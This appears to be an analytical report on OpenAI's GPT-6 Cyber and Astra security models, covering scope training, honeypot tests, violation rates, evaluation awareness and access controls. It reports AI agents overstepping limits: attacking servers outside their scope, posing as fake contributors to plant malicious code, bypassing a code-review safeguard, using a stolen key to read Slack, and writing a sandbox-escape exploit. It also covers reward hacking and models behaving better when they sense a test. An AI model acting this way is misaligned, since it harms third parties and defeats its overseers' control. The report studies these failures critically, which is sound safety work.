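Besides the pause in training and the stricter isolation and monitoring that came with Astra's rating, OpenAI now restricts use of each new Astra-based model for an initial period before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to customers who use Astra with tools. Scope training is meant to prevent the misbehavior that these measures contain once it has started.

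### How scope training works

The July agents' behavior is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Reinforcement learning can teach this by accident. Suppose a model gets one point for capturing the flag in a hard task. Honest work succeeds 1 percent of the time, while a shortcut through a neighboring server succeeds half of the time. If the model is trained on points alone, training favors the shortcut.

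The obvious fix is to penalize attacks on the server, but this works only if the grader catches enough of them. If the grader subtracts a point for each attack it catches, and catches 90 percent of them, cheating earns 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 points on average, so failing honestly scores better. If it catches only 40 percent, cheating still earns 0.1 points on average, ten times as much as honest work, and training favors the kinds of attack that the grader misses.

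According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used such penalties on Astra during training whenever cheating or unauthorized actions came up in other tasks, but built no training environments to reproduce the July incident. It also used many worked examples to teach the model general principles, including what common sense requires of an agent.

Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher who works on training and evaluation, told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation meant to mimic what happened at Hugging Face (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). He said the aim is for the model to follow instructions on "what you should touch and what you should not touch" inside a codebase or company.

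Wallace describes two abilities that can conflict. A penetration tester can stay within the authorized systems and still do a bad job by leaving half of them unexamined. A model could similarly learn to avoid penalties by giving up early near any boundary. A violation rate doesn't measure this, so it has to be read alongside the model's success at its assigned work. GPT-6 Cyber's strong ExploitGym score suggests that training did not make it give up too early, at least where the target is clearly marked.

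### The ExploitGym Honeypot

OpenAI developed its main scope test after the incident and used it first on Astra, then on GPT-6 Cyber. The test uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, some of which may be impossible. The model is given a flag to capture on an assigned target. OpenAI also hides a second copy of the flag in the supporting services around the target, which are much easier to break into.

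One of these services is a package registry, from which programs download code libraries. An agent can use it as an ordinary user, but a planted flaw lets ordinary users become administrators, read confidential files about the evaluation and steal the flag. Exploiting the flaw takes about as much work as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

The model may download a library from the registry. It may also fail the assigned task, and if the task is impossible, failing is the only right outcome. Attacking the registry is a violation even if the attack fails, though nothing physically prevents the model from trying. OpenAI believes a well-aligned model should know without a specific prohibition that the surrounding equipment isn't part of the assignment, no matter how many times its legitimate attempts have failed.

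OpenAI ran the test on GPT-6 Cyber with and without the safety instructions the model is given in deployment. Riley reports that without the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a supporting service in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With them, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

Astra's rate without the instructions was already 0 percent, the best possible score, so the honeypot can't measure any improvement from GPT-6 Cyber's additional scope training. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber probably came with the general model, as most of the gain in hacking ability did. The additional training could have made the model better at respecting written limits in a company's network, which is what Wallace describes, but measuring that would require a different test.

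The training may also have made the honeypot easier for GPT-6 Cyber, because the model had practiced on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI modeled the honeypot on the same incident. For Astra, the temptation was unfamiliar, so the honeypot tested whether general lessons carried over. Astra's result of zero is therefore better evidence of good judgment in new situations than GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07 percent, though neither result is evidence of much beyond this kind of task.

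The older models' scores also call for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4 percent of runs at its maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6-Cyber's reported rate is a tenth of Sol's, even though it is built on Sol and OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer requests for attack work. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives another launch figure for Sol leaving its authorized target, 48 percent.

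Extra training could have made GPT-5.6-Cyber more careful than Sol, but it is at least as likely that the test changed. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in late September, and the 55.4 percent figure applies only to maximum effort on problems chosen to be as frustrating as possible. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Sol would exaggerate or understate the progress by an unknown amount. The comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber is more reliable because OpenAI reported both rates at the same launch.

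### What the rates can show

GPT-6 Cyber's violation rate is about 79 times lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber's (5.51 ÷ 0.07). The reliability of that figure depends on the number of runs, which Riley does not give. OpenAI must have graded at least 1,334 runs of GPT-6 Cyber without the instructions, because one violation in 1,333 runs is 0.075 percent, which rounds to 0.08. It may have graded far more, since 7 violations in 10,000 runs also gives 0.07 percent.

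The true violation rate with the instructions could be above zero even though no violations were observed. If the model violates scope with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so *n* runs without a violation give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

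The table works this out for two possible sizes of the test, assuming that OpenAI did equally many runs with and without the instructions.

| | If 1,400 runs | If 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without instructions | 1 | 7 |
| Plausible true rate (95% interval) | 0.002% to 0.40% | 0.03% to 0.14% |
| Improvement on 5.51% | 14-fold to about 3,000-fold | 38-fold to 196-fold |
| Upper bound after zero violations with instructions | 0.21% | 0.03% |
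| Chance of seeing zero if the instructions had no effect | 37% | 0.1% |

GPT-6 Cyber does much better than its predecessor on this test, since even the least favorable figure is a 14-fold fall. The figure of 79 is uncertain, though. If it is based on one bad run, a second bad run would have halved it.

It is much less certain that the instructions help. Even if they had no effect, GPT-6 Cyber would complete a test of 1,400 runs without a violation more than a third of the time. OpenAI would need about 4,300 runs with the instructions and no violations to have good evidence that they had lowered a violation rate of 0.07 percent. The difference between GPT-6 Cyber's one violation and Astra's none is also too small to show that the security training made GPT-6 Cyber less careful.

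Without the instructions, one would expect about 55,100 violations from GPT-5.6-Cyber and 700 from GPT-6 Cyber in a million comparable runs. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber might commit none, but the test could rule out only totals above 300 if it had 10,000 runs, or above about 2,100 if it had 1,400. The 2,100 limit is higher than 700 because 1,400 runs are too few to set a lower one, not because the instructions should be expected to increase violations.

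The analysis above assumes the runs are independent, which makes the test look more informative than it is. OpenAI took a subset of ExploitGym's problems and surrounded them with two kinds of planted service. Running the model 100 times on one problem gives a good idea of how it behaves on that problem, but little idea of how it would behave on another. If GPT-6 Cyber tends to exploit a particular registry flaw that OpenAI didn't plant, no number of repeats would reveal this.

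When violations are this rare, the individual cases are more informative than the rate, because the rate counts very different behavior the same way. An agent that probes the registry once, realizes its mistake and reports it adds one violation, as does an agent that takes over the registry and hides the fact.

### Whether the model knows it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real work. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The published measurements are for Astra, but GPT-6 Cyber is built on the same model, so there is little reason to expect it to be much less likely to recognize a test.

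Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 percent at maximum effort. Because this awareness was so frequent and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

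OpenAI found significantly more reasoning about grading and monitoring in the honeypot test than in simulated everyday work. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also touched on how the honeypot was set up. A model can suspect that a task is impossible without recognizing the honeypot, and that suspicion is reasonable after hours of failing at the same problem. It could still change the model's behavior, because a model that thinks it was given an impossible task may guess that it is being tested for cheating.

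A rough estimate of how much awareness could matter assumes that GPT-6 Cyber never leaves scope when it recognizes a test. If it recognized half of the tests, its rate in the remaining runs would be 0.14 percent instead of 0.07. If it recognized 90 percent, the rate would be 0.7 percent, still much lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber's. Awareness at the levels Apollo measured would therefore weaken OpenAI's result but not overturn it.

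This calculation is limited because Apollo could count only awareness that the model put into words. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and can do more without writing anything down, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI's other evidence is a little more reassuring. In its simulation of everyday coding work, Astra received about 53 percent fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned a possible test, the reduction was about 57 percent. If awareness were responsible for Astra's better behavior, removing those cases should have narrowed the gap.

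Future models may find the honeypot easier to recognize, which would make the test less useful. OpenAI has described the test publicly in some detail, and models learn from public text. It has also become a routine part of releases, appearing again in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the October model GPT-6.1 Terra.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. A security model does most of its training in practice environments, where attacks are harmless and often the goal. If it mistakes a real network for another exercise, it may do things it would not do to a real company. The UK's AISI reports that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then went out of scope. For a cyber model, mistaking a real system for a fake one may well be the more dangerous error.

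### When nobody has drawn the line

AISI's own test of Astra is the best outside evidence on whether the model stays within authorized targets, and its results are considerably worse than the honeypot's. AISI gave Astra cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside internet, so Astra could not harm anyone.

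When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It attacked the suppliers of open-source software to try to reach its target through them. In some runs it invented false identities, earned a project's trust with useful contributions, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4 percent.

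In a subset of runs where violations were especially likely, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It asked the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead without permission after receiving only automated messages. Its reasoning sometimes identified these messages as automated.

Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation here, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that no real people were involved, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is why it attacked.

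Evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain the gap between the 12 percent and the near-zero honeypot results. If GPT-6 Cyber left scope in 12 percent of the tests it did not recognize as tests, it would have had to recognize 99.4 percent of the honeypot runs to bring the observed rate down to 0.07 percent. More likely, the two tests pose different problems. A package registry next to the target plainly belongs to somebody, but an open internet connection could be an oversight or a resource, and a model under pressure to succeed may choose the convenient reading. AISI also tested Astra, not GPT-6 Cyber, whose scope training might have given it a lower rate. Repeating AISI's test on GPT-6 Cyber would be the most direct way to learn what that training achieved.

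Even professional evaluators leave gaps like this. On August 3, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation, which began in July and used simulated networks built for such tests. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. The instructions had not specified how the agents could use the open internet.

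Commercial security tests usually have less clear boundaries. For example, a hospital might ask for a test of "our Larkspur installation", but the letters are stored with a cloud company that hasn't agreed to the test. Larkspur's settings contain a password that also opens the payroll system, and a nearby server that isn't on the list runs half of Larkspur's code. A careful tester would call the hospital about each of these. A model has to recognize that it should ask, and someone has to be available to answer. The hospital is less likely to have someone available if it bought an AI agent to test its systems overnight.

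The drop from 12 to 0.4 percent in AISI's results suggests that customers can do a lot about this by writing down what is off limits. Standing instructions are less dependable. OpenAI also tested models on office tasks with and without a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0. General advice to be careful may add little to a model that is already fairly careful, whereas with a specific rule such as "do not use the internet", the model doesn't have to guess what is allowed.

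### From test runs to real work

Even a very low rate produces violations when people run a model many times. At 0.07 percent, GPT-6 Cyber would go outside its authorized targets about once in 1,430 runs. A company that ran 100 agents a day would see about one violation every two weeks, on average.

The projection of 700 violations in a million runs applies only to the honeypot test, which OpenAI made as tempting as possible. Most real assignments are easier than ExploitGym's hardest problems, and most don't have a badly protected shortcut next to the target, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. It could also be higher if real work involves temptations that the honeypot leaves out.

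Violations will probably come in clusters, because copies of the same model in the same situation tend to make the same mistake and may influence one another. A company could run thousands of agents without trouble and then see dozens go wrong on the same afternoon. In 43 percent of a sample of Sol's honeypot runs, the model speculated about other agents that might be present and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in under 4 percent, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. A count of violations also doesn't measure severity, since a single probe of a registry counts the same as the compromise of 41 servers.

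The evidence on Astra from everyday work concerns programming, not security testing. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol redo the final step of each in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent). In one case, Astra was asked to deploy an emergency change and altered the deployment script to get past a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code. In another, it was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program.

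Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, even though flags in most other categories fell. This increase deserves more attention than its place in the system card suggests, because exposed credentials were part of how the July agents reached outside services. Penetration testers routinely look for credentials, but whether they may use one depends on whose it is and what it gives access to. A model that searches for credentials more often needs to be very good at telling which ones it may use.

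Scope tests built on real codebases and real objectives would answer some of these doubts. Real code contains the untidy boundaries that two planted services lack, and tests that use it should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual work. The Codex exercise shows that OpenAI can already make such tests fairly convincing. When a judge model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time; a rate of 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of those runs, far below the rates Apollo saw, though Apollo used different tasks.

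Real code alone won't provide realistic limits on what a tester may target. A Firefox developer's repository, for example, doesn't specify which of a client's suppliers a tester may touch. To train on such limits, OpenAI would need to replay actual penetration tests, including the contracts, the clients' incomplete email replies and the servers missing from the target lists. It would also need experienced testers to mark where authorization ended, and they won't always agree.

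## Who may use the model and under what controls

OpenAI designed scope training for honest customers whose agent might access the wrong system by mistake. It does little to stop dishonest customers, because the customer defines the scope. OpenAI tries to keep dishonest customers out through its Daybreak program, and to monitor the customers it admits. GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest rules in the program. An organization needs Daybreak Red access and then separate approval for the model.

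### What Blue and Red permit

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Blue users get OpenAI's general models, some with looser safeguards, but none of the cyber models. Daybreak Red adds the cyber models and covers penetration testing, exploit development and attack simulation. The table follows OpenAI's help page on Daybreak as it stood on November 21.

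| | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Every Red organization |
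| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Blue's advantage over public access has shrunk since August. OpenAI introduced Blue to give defenders frontier general models with safeguards suited to their work. But on Astra and every 6.1 and 6.2 model in the table, Blue customers now get the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers. Until then, a hospital's security team with Blue access has to choose between OpenAI's best general model and one that refuses fewer security requests.

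After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to switch it on, because it is off by default. OpenAI has also tightened the default for software that sends requests automatically. With older models, a request that didn't specify a tier got the highest one available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets the standard safeguards. This will break some scripts, but a program will no longer get more dangerous help than its developer wanted because the developer forgot to specify a tier.

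### How OpenAI vets applicants

Organizations that apply may have to prove their identity and describe their security work, their planned tasks and the accounts they will use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen security for others. This favors companies like Mozilla, whose fixes reach every Firefox user, over firms that protect only themselves. Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access.

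Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. A few individuals have Red access as an exception, but there is no way to apply for an exception. Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies pay rewards for, so limiting individuals to Blue excludes some skilled people from Red, along with people OpenAI would have trouble checking.

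Customers may use Daybreak only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A penetration-testing firm can use it on a client's network if the client has agreed. The firm can't give the client its access, resell it or build it into a product. OpenAI has a separate partner program for companies that want to serve outside users.

Customers must also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which covers work done without permission and work that goes beyond the permission a tester was given. Identity checks can't establish whether a hospital has agreed to a particular test of Larkspur, so OpenAI relies on customers' attestations and its own monitoring for that.

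### The first customers for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers through Codex and the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It said all Daybreak Red customers would get access later. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were using the model when it came out. All three companies make software or equipment that many other organizations depend on.

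The expansion had not happened by November 21, when OpenAI still required the separate approval, according to its help page. If all Red customers had the model by early December, the expansion happened in the two weeks after November 21.

Red customers probably lose less by waiting for GPT-6 Cyber than its publicity suggests. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, and can use Astra with fewer refusals. Irregular found Astra and GPT-6 Cyber about equally capable, and Astra costs half as much as GPT-6 Cyber, which is $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Teams that spend their days writing exploits have more reason to want the newer model than teams that mostly need to find flaws in their own code, which may not gain much from it.

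The launch also reportedly brought a new Daybreak Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had already started a program for these defenders on September 3, the day it released Astra. TECH+'s *OpenAIが重要インフラ向けサイバー防御に10億ドル投じる「Daybreak for Frontline Defenders」を発表* (2026) describes a $1 billion program that offers subsidized tools, training and technical help to water utilities, power companies and local governments. By October, OpenAI was advertising $1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders, presumably the same commitment. The credits pay for OpenAI's own products, so providing them costs OpenAI less than giving away $1 billion in cash.

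At list prices, $1 billion would pay for more than 800 runs the size of the Linux one. But a small water utility doesn't develop operating systems and may not employ anyone who could assess an exploit. It mostly needs someone to tell it which machines are exposed and help it update them without cutting off the water, so the training and technical help may be more useful to it than the credits.

### Willingness and skill

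OpenAI's August test of advanced attack requests is the clearest measure of what Red unlocks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of the requests, Sol under Blue answered 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent.

Refusals also add up over a long job. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts 57.3 percent of such requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts 95 percent. If a job needs five of them in a row and each refusal is independent of the others, GPT-5.5-Cyber gets through the job without a refusal 6 percent of the time (0.573⁵), compared with 77 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber (0.95⁵). Real refusals aren't independent, since a model that accepts the start of a job will often accept the rest, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even a smaller gap would explain why security researchers complained to OpenAI about GPT-5.5-Cyber.

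One example OpenAI published is a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's protected password store and reads Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. Sol refused with and without Blue access, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, although it was a Red model. Thieves use such programs to take over accounts, but a company's own attack team might use one to show managers how much an intruder could take from one infected laptop.

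The test behind the 2 percent figure contains only requests of this sort, which Blue isn't for, so the figure is a poor measure of Blue's usefulness. Filters outside the model can also block ordinary defensive work, and Blue relaxes those filters. A fair test of Blue would use requests involving the malware samples and incident reports that a security team handles every day, and count how many the standard filters block.

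The gap is larger on RemoteExploitBench, which, judging by its name, tests attacks on machines over a network. Astra with Blue access reportedly refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent. A model's score on such a test is roughly the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. For GPT-6 Cyber, both numbers must be at least 95 percent. Astra would score zero regardless of its skill because it attempted nothing, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is vastly better at attacking remote machines.

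Other evidence suggests that Astra is capable of cyber tasks. With its cyber safeguards off, it solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, and on ExploitGym it scored only 6.1 points below GPT-6 Cyber. Most of the RemoteExploitBench gap is therefore probably due to Astra refusing tasks rather than being unable to do them.

The label "Blue" is confusing because, according to OpenAI's help page, Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue customers. Astra would be unlikely to solve 42.4 percent of ExploitGym with those safeguards fully in place, since the default filters kept GPT-5.5 from solving anything in the original study. In its charts, OpenAI probably uses "Blue" for a test setup with the outside filters relaxed, as it did with Sol in August. If so, the refusals on RemoteExploitBench came from Astra's own training, and a Blue customer who tries Astra on exploit work today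 will get worse results than the ExploitGym chart shows.

It makes no difference to a buyer whether a model lacks the willingness or the skill to do a task, because the task goes unfinished either way. The distinction matters a great deal when judging the danger. OpenAI can make a model refuse again by changing a filter or retraining it, and can withhold a willing model from most of the world. But Astra, which OpenAI sells widely, already has the skill.

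### The controls and what they cost

Customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses they have registered in advance. A stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's requests, should therefore be useless from anywhere else. But a consultant at a client's office has to connect through their own firm's network, and cloud machines whose addresses change may have their requests rejected until an administrator updates the list.

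OpenAI's data rules protect its ability to notice abuse. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Security firms have a good reason to want this, because their requests may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's systems, but it leaves OpenAI with no record to examine if something looks wrong. OpenAI therefore requires customers with Zero Data Retention to set up Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks on their traffic, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. These customers get less privacy than they might expect, since OpenAI's systems still inspect their traffic even if OpenAI doesn't store it.

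Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention, and customers without Zero Data Retention have to trust OpenAI to protect the data it keeps. In July, OpenAI's own agents read secrets on its internal systems, which gives those customers reason to worry.

Account rules make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved user's account. Red organizations must use single sign-on, which routes every login through the employer's system, and must require proof of identity beyond a password. Single sign-on also lets an employer cut off a departing employee's access in one place. These measures are normal practice at large companies and cost them almost nothing.

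Individual Blue users have a stricter setup. They need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. They can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message, or use ordinary account recovery by email. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back, which is harsh but hard to avoid, because a thief could also exploit an easy recovery process. OpenAI originally set a deadline of September 1 for this setup, and its troubleshooting page still listed that date in August. OpenAI later moved the deadline for existing users to October 1 on its help page.

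OpenAI also confines Daybreak to internal work. A company must create a separate API project for it, and only the company's administrators can change that project's Daybreak settings. This keeps the company's customers from getting the looser safeguards through its public chatbot. The rules add some paperwork, and a researcher who needs access on a weekend may have to wait for an administrator.

The last control is blocking. Some safeguards apply even to Red customers, and OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Cyber lists detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity among the protections. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. GPT-6 Cyber may have inherited this feature, though its later training was partly designed to reduce refusals.

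Most blocked sessions will be honest, and careful vetting makes the honest share larger. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of malicious sessions but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest ones. For every 10,000 sessions, it will flag about 50 honest ones and usually the malicious one, so 98 percent of its alarms will be false. If better vetting halves the number of malicious sessions, that rises to 99 percent. The detector may still be worth having, because one missed attack could do more damage than 50 interrupted jobs. But OpenAI should expect nearly everyone who complains about a block to be telling the truth, and would do well to answer them quickly. A customer whose defensive request is blocked currently has to send support the exact message, the model, the time and a description of the task with sensitive details removed. This process is reasonable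 for a research project, but very slow for a team with an intruder in its network.

Codex has an "auto-review" mode that guards against the agent's mistakes more than against customers' bad intentions. It checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out, and can block destructive ones. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use it but did not require it. Given how often Astra went outside its scope in AISI's test when nobody had told it the limits, making auto-review compulsory for GPT-6 Cyber would be a sensible precaution, even if it slowed the work.

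Together, these controls are demanding but ordinary. A bank's security department probably meets most of them already. A two-person consultancy may need a week of setup, and a lone researcher can't qualify for Red. O'Shei points out that the volunteers who maintain small open-source projects are in a similar position.

### Anthropic's and Google's programs

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for vetted defenders has three tiers. Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. OpenAI officially has two tiers, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, which in practice creates a third.

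AI companies with restricted models are likely to favor similar applicants. Mozilla had access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April and to GPT-6 Cyber in November. A well-known software maker can get approval from several companies, but an applicant that one company finds hard to verify will probably be hard for the others to verify too.

The protection each program provides also depends on the other programs. If three companies offer equally capable models, an attacker needs to get into only one program, so that protection depends largely on the least careful company. OpenAI's rules against stolen keys would matter less if a rival let approved customers log in from anywhere. Shared minimum rules for vetting and account security would help, and should be easier to agree on than shared limits on what the models can do.

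### How long the lead could last

Access rules work only while an attacker can't get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come with no identity checks, and their developers can't revoke a user's copy. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability.

If that gap holds and is measured from release to release, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-5.6-Cyber would arrive in February or March 2027, one that matches Astra in March or early April, and one that matches GPT-6 Cyber in May or early June. Since Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are so close in ability, the March or early April estimate is the better guide to when defenders would lose most of their advantage, four or five months after GPT-6 Cyber's release.

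In the meantime, attackers can still use open models, which are less capable but useful. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of six to seven months means frontier models can complete tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. When a frontier model can handle a ten-hour task, an open one can handle a task of about four hours, which is enough for many real attacks. The lead is shortest for flaws whose fixes are already public, as Epoch's experiment with GLM 5.3 and Firefox showed.

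Vetting takes up part of the time customers have before open models catch up with Astra. The few Red customers who had GPT-6 Cyber for testing in late September could have about six months, while a customer approved in January would have two or three months. OpenAI can't make its checks much faster without weakening them, but it could first approve the organizations whose fixes protect the most other people, and its criteria already tend to favor them.

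Repairs use up far more of it. OpenAI says that by August, Patch the Planet, its open-source program with Trail of Bits, had identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of these, or one for every six issues. Some of the 858 were surely duplicates or false alarms, and the work was still going on, so the ratio understates what the program will eventually achieve. But after a project accepts a patch, users still have to install the new version. Fixing all 948 flaws in the Linux kernel within six months would take more than five accepted patches a day, including weekends, on top of the maintainers' other work.

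Each new restricted model starts another lead of six or seven months, so if the gap persists, defenders could always be searching with a model that attackers won't have for half a year. By the time an open model matches GPT-6 Cyber, the flaws it finds easily should be gone from well-maintained software, and a newer restricted model should have checked the code written since. This repeated lead, rather than a single one, seems to me the best argument for restricting access. It requires defenders to keep paying for each new model, and it works best for products like browsers, which update themselves within days. A factory that can restart its machines only during an annual shutdown may still have flaws found this autumn when open models catch up next summer.

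## How the press and security specialists responded

The case for restricting GPT-6 Cyber assumes that defenders will use their head start to repair software. Several news reports gave the impression that defenders had already done so. Specialists argued about these repairs, who gets the model, and how much OpenAI's sales plans shaped the release.

### What the coverage stressed

The story broke six weeks early, on September 24, when Forlini reported for Fortune that OpenAI would pair the model with a security product, much as it had paired its GPT models with ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI to preview GPT-6 Cyber within days, Fortune reports* (2026) relayed the report the same day.

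Reporters emphasized different parts of the launch announcement. Shao, also in Fortune, focused on OpenAI's push to sell to enterprises. Johnson, in CyberScoop, wrote about the guardrails OpenAI had added after its models' hacks that summer. Riley stressed scope, and Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, covered both the stronger exploits and the tighter safeguards. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) led with the totals, while Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, also gave the price per exploit. The Register's coverage is harder to characterize, because Bot Mutiny cites it on what the Critical rating means but relies on another site's summary.

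OpenAI supplied most of the numbers in these reports, so their agreement confirms less than it might seem to. The company briefed reporters the day before the release. Bot Mutiny admits that it read the announcement but not the system card. Riley did report a less flattering assessment from an outside lab, Irregular, which considered GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable.

The most common mistake was to describe candidate patches as fixes, as Fadilpašić and Leong did for Linux. OpenAI wrote only that its pipeline had "validated and generated patches" for 948 flaws, and Markovic (2026) reported the same in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. Johnson went furthest, reporting that the software's owners had patched everything, including the Firefox flaws and a critical one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. But Riley wrote the same day that Mozilla had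 shipped fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws, and OpenAI said only that kernel maintainers were moving quickly. The mistake could lead people who run Linux servers to think that a single update would protect them from all 948 exploits.

Bot Mutiny also calls ExploitGym an OpenAI evaluation, although the University of California, Berkeley led the project. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) attributes the Linux run to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber.

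### The Linux details that most reports missed

Despite that mistake, OpenNET, a Russian technology site, published some of the most useful details of the Linux run. It reports that OpenAI checked the exploits on typical Linux distributions with standard defenses turned on, including KASLR and SMEP. OpenAI also tried exploits in the more restricted environment of kernelCTF, a Google hacking competition, where 21 gained higher privileges, or about 2 percent if OpenAI tried all 948.

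That is encouraging for people who can run a kernel with so little exposed to attack, but most Linux users can't give up that many features. The result is also impressive for the model, because one automated run produced nearly as many such exploits as the 26 that contestants had demonstrated at kernelCTF in all of 2026.

The agents also wrote exploits for 291 flaws that leak information. An attacker can't take over a machine with a leak alone, but may be able to use it to learn the memory addresses that KASLR hides and then gain root through a different flaw.

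OpenNET compares the cost of each root exploit with the prizes for similar exploits at the Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN hacking contests, which are $20,000 to $70,000, or 16 to 55 times higher. But a prize reflects what a sponsor will pay rather than what the exploit cost to develop, and contests may have stricter requirements than OpenAI's tests. Dividing the total $1.21 million by the 21 kernelCTF successes gives about $57,600 each, which is within the prize range. This overstates their cost, since the same money also paid for all the other exploits. The saving is probably large on ordinary systems and much less certain on the best-protected ones.

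One episode bears on whether agents stay within scope. An agent's attacks on kernel code kept crashing, and it traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment. It added the flaw to its report, and at the next stage an agent wrote an exploit for QEMU too. OpenNET doesn't report that any agent used the exploit to escape the test machine, but such an exploit could make escape possible. Riley and Johnson both emphasized scope training, but neither mentions this episode.

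The first reader to comment on OpenNET's article asked how many of the 948 exploits the AI had hallucinated. Probably few of them were, because according to OpenNET a person checked every exploit and patch at the end.

### Government warnings and the summer's attacks

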